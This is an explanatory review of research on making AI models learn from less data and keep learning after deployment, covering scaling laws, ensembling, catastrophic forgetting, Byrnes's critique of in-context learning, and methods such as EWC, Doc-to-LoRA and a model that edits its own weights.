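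The comparison depends on equating a synapse with a weight, which could be wrong in either direction. Estimates for the adult brain run from 100 to 150 trillion synapses, or 20 to 30 times Dwarkesh's guess for the number of weights in a frontier model. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, so a synapse might be worth many weights. But Byrnes points out that engineers use 22 parameters to describe the physics of a real transistor, even though a computer's operation usually depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. Much of a neuron's complexity could be equally irrelevant.

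Artificial networks also reuse their weights. An image recogniser can apply one edge detector to every part of a picture, but the visual cortex needs separate circuits for different parts of the visual field.

Gwern finds the size comparison puzzling for another reason. GPT-3 had about a thousandth as many weights as the brain has synapses. If each synapse is worth many weights, GPT-3 had less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity, which seems too small a fraction given what it could do. Children can also recover remarkably well after surgeons remove half of their brain. It seems that either the brain has a lot of spare capacity or synapse count is a poor measure of capacity.

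Gwern nevertheless proposes a way in which size could matter far more than the Chinchilla law allows. The proposal is to train a hugely oversized network briefly on a small, diverse and carefully filtered dataset, using a very high learning rate, which means changing the weights by large amounts at each step. The large steps would keep the network from settling into solutions that merely memorise the data, and eventually "catapult" it into one that generalises. A bit like a child, the network would perform badly until late in training and would remember few individual examples. An article about why adults forget their early years prompted the proposal, but the mechanism comes from experiments on artificial networks. Gwern calls the idea "unlikely" but suggests testing it on models with several trillion weights.

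### Going over the same text again

Simply making a network larger without adding data tends to fail. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person gets by adulthood. With ordinary training methods, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental details of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold in other text.

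Training on the same text several times runs into the same problem. Each full pass through the training data is an epoch, and developers of large models have usually stopped at about one. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that four epochs work almost as well as a single pass over four times as much text, but later passes add little. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law. The penalty is zero for a single pass, grows with further passes, and is larger for big models on small datasets. Strong weight decay cuts the penalty by about 70%. It shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it.

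Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that change, larger models were reliably better. The loss term for model size also shrank much faster as models grew than in the Chinchilla law, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of about 0.34, so the Chinchilla exponents partly reflect how people happened to train their models. Even so, the paper's fit implies that an infinitely large model would need only 2.3 times less data to match the ordinary recipe.

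Ensembling, an old technique in which researchers train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions, helped more. Each network learns somewhat different patterns and makes somewhat different mistakes. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the ordinary recipe, and the estimated limit, for infinitely many infinitely large models, is 5.17 times. One small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

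Their most striking result came from further training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Tokens of mathematical text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Default settings | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches, several epochs | 4 billion | 35.8% |
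| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 4 billion | 40.6% |
| Default settings | 73 billion | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But part of the improvement reflects a badly tuned baseline. Smaller batches alone, which make the program update the weights more often, closed almost half of the difference between the two default runs.

Earlier recipes for training on repeated data kept settings such as weight decay fixed, so adding computation eventually made the models worse. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) extended these methods by working out how the settings should change with model size, the amount of text and the number of epochs. When they also used ensembling, loss on 100 million tokens kept falling as computation increased. It fell below 3.20, compared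 with 3.35 under the earlier recipe, which is equivalent to reducing the number of equally likely next tokens from about 28 to 24.

This work is the basis for the quadrillion-weight networks that Vegesna and colleagues have in mind. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, their formula recommends about 7,000 times as many weights as the Chinchilla law, spread across an ensemble. This is an enormous extrapolation, because the experiments used at most 400 million tokens and individual models of at most 398 million weights. The experiments also don't show that a network of the recommended size would learn as efficiently as a person.

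The largest measured gain for language models trained from scratch comes from the same company. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens and combined them in an ensemble. They repeatedly raised the learning rate to move a network out of its current solution, lowered the rate to let it settle into another, and saved a copy, which avoided starting a new network for every member of the ensemble. After a warm-up, each copy also learned from the predictions of the one before it. They then used a small amount of held-out text to decide how much each copy's predictions should count. After 960 epochs in total, the ensemble was about 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard baseline measured by loss, and 16 times measured by average accuracy on three question-answering tests.

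Essentially nothing in these methods comes from neuroscience. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers used ensembling and weight decay on small datasets long before LLMs. Mandal and colleagues take their guiding idea from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal in which a predictor averages over every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler explanations more weight. Their method can be seen as a crude approximation of this. Its main version uses 128 copies of a network in place of all possible explanations.

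### Making more data

Another way to stretch a dataset is to generate new text from it. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues (2025) find pairs of documents in the training set that cover similar things. They train a model to write one document of each pair when given the other, then run it over the whole collection to produce new documents, which they mix with the originals. Ordinary pretraining learns patterns within each document, and this method also learns from different documents that express the same idea.

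On models with 3 and 6 billion weights, it recovered up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much unique data. Because each additional document helps less than the last, this gain is equivalent to having less than 12 times the data. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, it is equivalent to about six times.

Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and began training with data that contain no language. Their program fills a grid with cells and repeatedly updates each one based on its neighbours, using a rule that a small random neural network supplies. It generates many sequences with different rules and discards those that are too regular or too chaotic. To predict the grid's next state, a transformer has to work out the hidden rule from the sequence so far, a skill that is also useful for reading. After about 160 million tokens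 of this, ordinary pretraining reached a given loss 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting instead with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less.

Neither method came from studying the brain. Still, the cellular-automata result fits the point that a learner's head start can matter as much as its learning procedure. It also suggests that engineers can supply some of that head start with few resources and without knowing what evolution built into newborns.

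The largest data savings so far are outside language. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied the repeated-data methods to molecules, DNA and crystal structures. The resulting models matched baselines trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. After some further training, the DNA model also matched a published model that had used about 800 times as much data, but the two models differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole 800-fold difference to the method.

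### Laboratories betting on a bigger jump

Investors have begun to fund companies that aim for much more than a factor of ten. The most prominent is Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory that Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded in late 2025. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January. It has no product yet. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company is considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. It also describes Core Automation, which the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded with a similar aim.

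Flapping Airplanes does take the brain as an example. *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, by its investor Sequoia, describes the company's goal as models "inspired by the data efficiency of biology", and TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* presents its philosophy as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it. The connection to neuroscience is fairly weak, though, because the founders take from the brain the fact that much more efficient learning is possible, which they could have learned by watching a child. If they succeed with a learning method they invented themselves, the result may resemble the brain even though it wasn't derived from it.

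### How much of the gap these gains could close

Many of these savings overlap, so they can't all be multiplied together. The 12.9-fold gain from Mandal and colleagues already includes oversized networks, heavy regularisation, repeated passes and ensembling, so multiplying it by the fivefold gain from Kim and colleagues would count the same improvements twice. Synthetic documents and cellular automata might add something separate. If both worked in full alongside the rest, which is an optimistic assumption, the total gain would be about 13 × 6 × 1.5, or a little over 100. The raw gap is a factor of 100,000 to a million, so a factor of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 would remain.

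The raw gap is an unfair target, since frontier models know far more than any one person. But the fits by Kim and colleagues are another reason for caution, because loss falls with more data at almost the same rate under all of their recipes, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. Better training therefore saves a roughly constant proportion of the data, whether the dataset is small or large. If people really do learn on a steeper curve, these methods have not reproduced it.

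On the other hand, engineers have barely started trying to make models learn from less data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, and better model recipes only 3.7-fold. These figures measure computation, not sample efficiency, but they show where the recent progress came from. Developers had plenty of text and worked on improving it, so their slow progress on sample efficiency is weak evidence that they can't improve it.

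Byrnes objects that repeated training does not make a model learn like a person. People who replay a conversation in their heads are usually not paying attention to anything new, so replay takes the place of new experience, whereas a model needs only more computation to replay its data. Over 960 epochs, Mandal and colleagues' system processed the equivalent of 96 billion tokens, several hundred times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. This extra processing matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model learns as people do, but not to a company that is short of text and has spare computing power.

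The same experiment allows a more direct comparison with people, one that doesn't depend on the million-fold ratio. Its 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, somewhat fewer than a twelve-year-old has heard. With every improvement, the system answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, where guessing would get about 25%. A typical twelve-year-old has also had a body, a classroom and someone to ask, so the comparison doesn't isolate differences in learning methods. Still, the best published recipe for learning from a child's quantity of text produces a system much less capable than the child. Premise 2 looks right about scale alone, but whether it is right about better training remains an open question.

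## Continual learning after training ends

Even if a model could learn from as little text as a child does, it would by default stop learning when its developers released it. A new employee at an insurance company spends the first year learning which forms customers always fill in wrongly and which flood claims deserve a second look, and is far better at the job by the end. A model that handles claims for the same year has the same weights at the end as at the start. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

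### What counts as continual learning

AI companies compensate for fixed weights in several ways. The simplest is a long context, which here would mean putting the whole year's claims into the model's input. Several models accept one to two million tokens (two million is about 25 novels). The model can adapt to the input through in-context learning, but long inputs are expensive to process, models often miss things in the middle, and the adaptation is lost once the input is removed.

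A model can also write notes to itself, such as "ask for photographs before approving a burst-pipe claim". Outside software saves these notes and adds them to later inputs. Retrieval works similarly on a larger scale, with a program searching a database for passages relevant to the current task and adding them to the input. Notes and databases last, but the model has to interpret each entry again every time it appears in the input.

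The developer can also collect new data and train another version. This does change the weights, and in a loose sense ChatGPT, the product, has been learning since 2022, because its developers keep correcting faults that users found in earlier versions. But this learning comes in large steps, months apart, and people decide what goes into each one.

Continual learning means making lasting gains without losing old skills, but this definition doesn't specify where the knowledge must be stored. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) defines it as becoming more competent as the world changes, and counts rewritten instructions as readily as changed weights. This seems sensible, since an employer mostly cares whether the model gets better at the job.

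By that standard, notes already help. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) gave a model with fixed weights six kinds of simulated household chore, one kind after another, with ten practice attempts at each. It changed only the harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions, tools and memories. The model's average success rate was 47% with a harness that never changed, 56% with simple retrieval, 61% with a more selective memory system, and higher still with the paper's own method. On chores that involved cooling something, the selective memory system raised the success rate from 9.5% to 57%.

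Notes have to be kept up to date, though. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) tested frozen harnesses and continually revised ones on the same later tasks. The frozen harnesses fell further behind the less those tasks resembled earlier ones.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while it is in use. A very small network shows what goes wrong. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that start at 0. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 2. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 0.

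Training on task A raises both weights equally, because they contribute equally to the error, until each is 1 and the network correctly outputs 2. Training on task B then lowers only *w*₁, to 0, because the second input is 0. The network now gets task B right, but its output for task A has dropped from 2 to 1.

The network is big enough for both tasks. With *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 2 it would get both right, and it would reach those values if training alternated between the tasks. But when training uses only task B, nothing raises *w*₂. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and found that it quickly lost the ability to do the first set of sums.

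Large models have the same problem. *HERD* (2026) trained a language model on 25 tasks in sequence. With plain training, its score on a school mathematics test fell by 70 points within the first four tasks, and its score on a test of following instructions fell by 49. Its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge changed by no more than 12 points. The model may have mostly lost habits, such as working through a problem in steps, while keeping most of the facts it knew.

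Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Many networks contain units that output max(0, *wx* + *b*), which is 0 whenever *wx* + *b* is negative. Suppose that *x* always lies between 0 and 1, *w* is 1, and one large training step on task A pushes *b* to −2. The unit now outputs 0 for every input. If task B needs it to output *x*, training cannot help, because a slight change to *w* or *b* still leaves the output at 0. The gradient is therefore zero, so backpropagation leaves *w* and *b* unchanged and the unit never recovers.

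In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* that a neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks. They trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two kinds, and so on for thousands of pairs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

### Can a model with fixed weights imitate a learner?

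Learning in context avoids the problems caused by changing a model's weights. But in March 2026 Byrnes, the brain-like AGI theorist, argued that it can't replace weight changes, however large the model, at least for the kind of learning he considers most important.

His central examples are AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a career. Both learn new concepts as well as new facts, build later concepts on earlier ones, and work out things that nobody showed them. Both also have an update rule that permanently changes the network's weights or the brain's synapses.

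Byrnes then imagines training a transformer on the record of a deep Q-network learning to play the Atari game Breakout. The deep Q-network estimates how much reward each action will bring and adjusts its weights when the estimates turn out wrong. It starts by playing at random and improves over a million moves. Once the transformer is good at predicting the next move in the record, its developers fix its weights and let it play by outputting the move it rates most probable.

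This transformer might play as well as the deep Q-network did at the end of the record. The deep Q-network could keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies that aren't in the record, but Byrnes doesn't think the transformer would. The deep Q-network improves because each change to its weights builds on all the previous ones. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input.

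Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could do this, because Solomonoff induction would eventually pick out the deep Q-network's own learning algorithm from all the computable explanations of the data and run it. Training a transformer searches only the far smaller set of computations that a transformer with fixed weights can perform, and settles on whichever best predicts the data. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that set to include a working copy of a different large-scale learning algorithm. He says the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps and change the weights, but then the learning comes from that algorithm and not from imitation.

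For people, this means an LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, because plenty of people at both stages have written things down. It can't imitate how Joe changes during the month, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent developing a field that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes doesn't conclude that LLMs are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence. He also expects someone to invent a system that learns continually, but he thinks it will contain code that changes weights.

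Some research seems to contradict Byrnes. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced algorithm distillation, in which a transformer trains on the learning histories of many reinforcement learning agents and then gets better at new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes suspects that these transformers have mostly learned the agents' strategies. If you watch a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you have learned how to beat the boss, which is different from learning how to learn. He suggests cutting the learning histories off well before the agents reach their best play and seeing whether the transformer keeps improving beyond that point. He knows of no convincing result of this kind.

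A reader of his argument did report a miniature example. The reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 pulls, and the network continued to learn up to the 100th pull. But that strategy needs only a running count and an average for each machine, which are much easier to hold in activations than a million steps of changing weights.

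### Linear algebra from the textbooks alone

Byrnes often makes the same point with a thought experiment. An LLM is trained on text stripped of all linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the subject further.

Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Linear algebra consists of many connected concepts, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, and a typical textbook sentence relates one of them to another. To a reader who knows none of them, the sentence is gibberish. A person gets past this by studying for weeks. Their brain changes as they study, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week is easy by the fourth. The model's weights never change, so every sentence remains as hard for it as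 it would be for a beginner.

The number of layers makes this worse. A transformer with 100 layers can do about 100 successive rounds of processing before it outputs a token, and during those rounds information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. None of this is in the weights, so the model would have to build up this understanding from the beginning, within those 100 rounds, for every token it produces.

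One objection is that reasoning models write out their thoughts. Each token they write goes back in at the bottom layer, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning in a 100-layer model allow up to a million successive rounds of processing. A model could work out what a matrix is, write down a good explanation, and build on it later.

Byrnes answers that the written reasoning is like another textbook. The existing books already explain matrices well, and if the model couldn't understand those explanations, it won't understand its own. He compares it to a mathematician who sends her notes back in time to herself before she had studied the subject. The notes would help a little, but her younger self would still need weeks of learning. His main critic in the discussion thinks reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, notice when one isn't working, and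 try another. In the critic's view, this would be messy and inefficient, as the human development of linear algebra was.

The critic also argues that stored activations can do the job of updated weights. As a transformer processes text, each token *i* leaves behind a key **k**ᵢ, which determines when that token is relevant, and a value **v**ᵢ, which carries the information it supplies. Later tokens send out a query **q** and collect the values whose keys match it. In a simplified form of attention, the result is

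Σ **v**ᵢ(**k**ᵢ · **q**) = (Σ **v**ᵢ**k**ᵢᵀ) **q**.

The bracket on the right is a matrix that multiplies **q** as a weight matrix would, and every new token adds to it, so reading alters a kind of temporary weight. Byrnes himself cites 2022 research by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, who found that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of real weight updates.

He sees the number of steps as the problem. A low layer can use only what equally low layers computed for earlier tokens, so layer 5 of the next token cannot use an idea that took 80 layers to form. The idea can reach that layer only as written words, and a single word carries far less information than the thousands of numbers that produced it.

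The remaining reply is that AI may not need to learn so much. Someone who invents a better way of training networks can usually work with existing ideas from statistics and computer science, which the models already know. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code could finish many day-long programming tasks without learning anything new, and that LLMs are in roughly that position. If so, the linear algebra case concerns work that needs new concepts, and it doesn't show how much valuable work needs them.

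As indirect evidence, Byrnes notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models struggle in unusual private codebases, and that mathematicians had not seen them invent useful new concepts. AI has since produced mathematics that weakens the last point, although a new proof does not always need a new concept. Byrnes and his critic agree that the models of early 2026 would fail in the thought experiment, but disagree about whether more training of the same kind would eventually lead one to succeed. The limit on layers can't settle that alone, because a model can get around it by writing out its reasoning. The answer depends on how much understanding a model can put into words that it will later read with the same weights, and only an experiment can show that.

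### Models that know nothing after 1930

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but several groups have trained models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran the closest test in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, so its training data should contain nothing about digital computers. They then gave a series of such models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

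The models did far worse than identical ones trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was either a single line of code, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

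This fits what Byrnes would expect, but it is weak evidence. The model is tiny by current standards, and errors in scanning old books made its training much less efficient. It was also given only a handful of example programs rather than a textbook. Some text from after the cut-off had got into its training data, since it knew about the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes similar models with an earlier cut-off, but it tests how surprising later historical events are to the models and whether they can recall those events. These tests provide little evidence about learning new concepts.

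Hassabis has proposed a much harder version, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon'*. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The system would have to come up with the theory itself, without the textbooks that Byrnes's imaginary model gets. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, expects an LLM to fail. He thinks it could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions but could not have arrived at the assumptions themselves, because there was too little experimental data to infer them from.

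A failure would be hard to interpret, however, and much less informative than a success. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cut-off would leave less. Current training methods need so much data that a model restricted to that text might fail at general relativity simply because it was a poor model.

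### Replay and protected weights

If learning in context isn't enough, something has to change the weights without ruining them. The two classic methods both have links to neuroscience.

Replay mixes old examples in with the new. In the two-weight network, alternating between the tasks moves *w*₁ towards 0 and *w*₂ towards 2, which solves both. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored also fired together when it later slept. The following year McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly explained this by proposing that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, using patterns that overlap little, and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new. DeepMind's Atari programs of the 2010s used replay and helped make the parallel with the brain famous. The computer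 scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used replay in 1992 to get more out of a learning program's limited experience.

Replay works well, but it requires keeping the old data and paying to process it again. In the 25-task experiments of *HERD*, the largest drop on any earlier task was 8 points with simple replay, against 22 with plain sequential training. The paper's own method, which combines distillation with a harness that keeps changing, did better on general ability. After all 25 tasks, the difference in general ability between the trained model and the untouched one was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the trained model had gained between 60 and 92 points on five of the tasks.

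Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, avoids storing old data. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2017, citing evidence from mice that some of the connections an animal strengthens while learning a skill persist through later learning. After task A, the method estimates how important each weight is. While training on task B, it adds a penalty for moving the important ones:

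*L* = *L*_B + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)².

*L*_B is the error on task B, *w*ᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after task A, *F*ᵢ is that weight's estimated importance, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. With this penalty, one network learned ten Atari games in sequence, though not as well as ten separate networks would have.

The two-weight network shows EWC's limitation. Both weights matter equally to task A, so EWC resists changes to both. If the penalty counts as much as the error on task B, *w*₁ settles at 0.5 and *w*₂ stays at 1. The network then gives 1.5 on task A and 0.5 on task B, which are both wrong. Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 2, but EWC can't represent that requirement because it rates each weight separately. This weakness is serious in practice. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks on handwritten digits, two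 at a time, and then had them identify any of the ten. Accuracy with EWC was about 20%, no better than with no protection, whereas a form of replay got above 90%.

### Continual backpropagation and Oak Lab

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to prevent loss of plasticity. It trains the network as usual while keeping a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the output. Every so often it replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones. A new unit gets random incoming weights, so it may pick up something useful, and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't disturb the rest of the network. The algorithm doesn't replace new units for a while, so they have time to develop. With this change, the network that had declined on thousands of image pairs kept learning new ones well.

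The idea came from machine learning, where Sutton and others had worked on generating random features and keeping the useful ones. Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what the human brain uses. They think continual learning is unavoidable because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's approximations will always be wrong somewhere, so it must keep revising them, however much data it trained on beforehand.

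Sutton says the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the image experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers tested the network only on the pair it was currently learning. It could still learn the 2,000th pair, but they didn't test whether it still remembered the first. An algorithm that tracks which units matter could perhaps also protect them from change, but that would be a further step, and EWC shows how hard it is to judge importance correctly.

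### Updating part of the network

Several newer methods change only some of a model's weights, or change them at different speeds. Google's Titans design, published in December 2024, adds a small memory network that adjusts its weights during use, particularly when the input is surprising, while the larger model stays fixed. Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, extends this to a range of update speeds. Some layers update almost immediately, others more slowly, and the slowest retain older knowledge.

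Nested Learning draws explicitly on the brain, where fast and slow waves of activity coordinate different groups of neurons. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Behrouz himself doubted that the method would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just makes a model forget a little less. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut were already experimenting with fast and slow weights in 1987.

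Sparse memory finetuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives a model a very large bank of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. When the model trains on a new fact, the method changes only the slots used heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. It chooses them with a formula that search engines use to find words distinctive of a document. After training on new facts, the model's score on a set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after conventional training that taught the same facts equally well.

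Sparse memory finetuning resembles the hippocampus, which also avoids overwriting by storing different memories in patterns that overlap little, so it is a fairly good example of a brain-like method that wasn't derived from the brain.

### Writing a document into the weights

Speed is another obstacle. A person can read a memo once and remember the gist, whereas training a model on a memo takes many small steps. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce the necessary weight changes directly.

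LoRA, the technique in the name, leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + α*BA*.

*B* is tall and narrow, *A* is short and wide, and α is a scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million weights. When *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain about 65,000, or 256 times fewer.

The usual way to put a document into such a correction is context distillation. The model answers questions with the document in its input, and a copy without the document trains until it gives the same answers. Doc-to-LoRA replaces that training with a hypernetwork *H*, which takes in a document *c* and outputs *B* and *A* in one pass. Its own training minimises

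KL( *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ‖ *p*_H(c)(*y* | *x*) ),

which measures how far the corrected model's answers *y* to a question *x* differ from those the original model gives when it has the document. On a reading test, the corrected model achieved 82.5% of the score that the original got with the passage in its input. The update took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary context distillation.

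In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a model with 284 billion weights, about 20 times larger than in any earlier work of this kind. The model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with a correction generated from an unseen document, and 63.4% without it, so the correction carries a lot of the document's wording. The researchers have not yet tested it on practical tasks.

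A reader offered Doc-to-LoRA to Byrnes as a counterexample, but it didn't change his mind. The training target supports his position, because the hypernetwork learns to reproduce what the original model could already do with the document in its input. If a model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in context, the method has no understanding to transfer. The correction to the model's weights also grows with the length of the document, so a career's worth of reading would need a very large one. Doc-to-LoRA is useful because it makes temporary learning last, but it doesn't overcome the limits of in-context learning.

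### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights a programming session in which it could inspect and change those weights. The model could also see its own graded answers to practice math problems, look at its internal activations, and test an edit before submitting it. The software blocked backpropagation, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning.

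In five of the first eight sessions with a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew without changing its weights. It submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models from the same family could not do this. One with nine billion weights submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The successful edit added 0.5 to a number that controls how quickly running memory fades in many of the model's layers. Its main effect was that fewer answers hit the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. So the model learned no new mathematics, but it did identify a fault in its own behavior and partly correct it. Continual learning requires improvements to build on one another, but each session started again from the original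 weights. The experiment didn't draw on neuroscience, and brains don't work this way, since people can't inspect and edit their synapses.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Most of these methods come with a test that suits them. In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues tried to compare eight methods on equal terms. They measured backward transfer, which is the average of *R*_Kk − *R*ₖₖ over all tasks but the last, where *R*ᵢₖ is the score on task *k* after the model has learned *i* of the *K* tasks. A negative value means forgetting. They also measured forward transfer, which is how much earlier tasks help with tasks the model has not yet trained on.

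Some of the eight methods rewrite the model's instructions. Others train it on examples, sometimes using its own previous version as a teacher (self-distillation), or by reinforcement learning. Two compress information from the input into small or temporary changes.

| What changes | Test | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation kept or improved on all three starting scores | Rewritten instructions gave a large gain in finance, then lost nearly all of it |
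| Particular facts | Wikipedia at four dates between November 2025 and February 2026 | Reinforcement learning picked up changes without damaging other facts | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed |
| Slow trends | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation improved on future years | Reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions got worse |
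| The results of the model's own actions | Chains of linked tasks in an email program | Both methods tested beat no learning at all | Success fell close to zero on ten-step chains |

No method performed best on every task. Self-distillation keeps the model close to its earlier version, which protects skills but makes outdated beliefs harder to replace. Reinforcement learning did well on changed facts, where the feedback was clear, but badly on share prices, where luck decides many outcomes. The share-price result calls for some caution because fewer future years were left to test on as training went on.

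The researchers used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for all but the email test, and a larger one might behave differently. But larger models will still face the conflict between keeping old knowledge and revising it. A claims handler has to remember how to read a policy while forgetting last year's limits, and something has to determine which knowledge to keep. The researchers had already sorted the data into stages, which made the problem easier than it would be at work.

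### The forecasts of 2025

In June 2025 Dwarkesh called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and expected a solution to take years. In August Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem would be easier to solve than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, thought companies only needed to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

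With a few weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if he meant models that keep updating their weights while in use. In late November, Fan and colleagues still described the normal practice as training a model once, freezing it and deploying it. Douglas was closer if he meant that models would behave as though they had learned. Software that saves and condenses a model's working record helped GPT-6 Astra master unfamiliar games, and notes can improve a model's performance over weeks of similar tasks. Dwarkesh has been right so far on the narrower question of whether deployed models would learn on the job as people do.

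Deployed models don't keep learning partly because companies have good reasons to keep their weights fixed. A model that learned from every conversation would also learn from people trying to corrupt it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer apply to a model that has changed since. We therefore can't infer from today's products that the laboratories have no better methods for continual learning.

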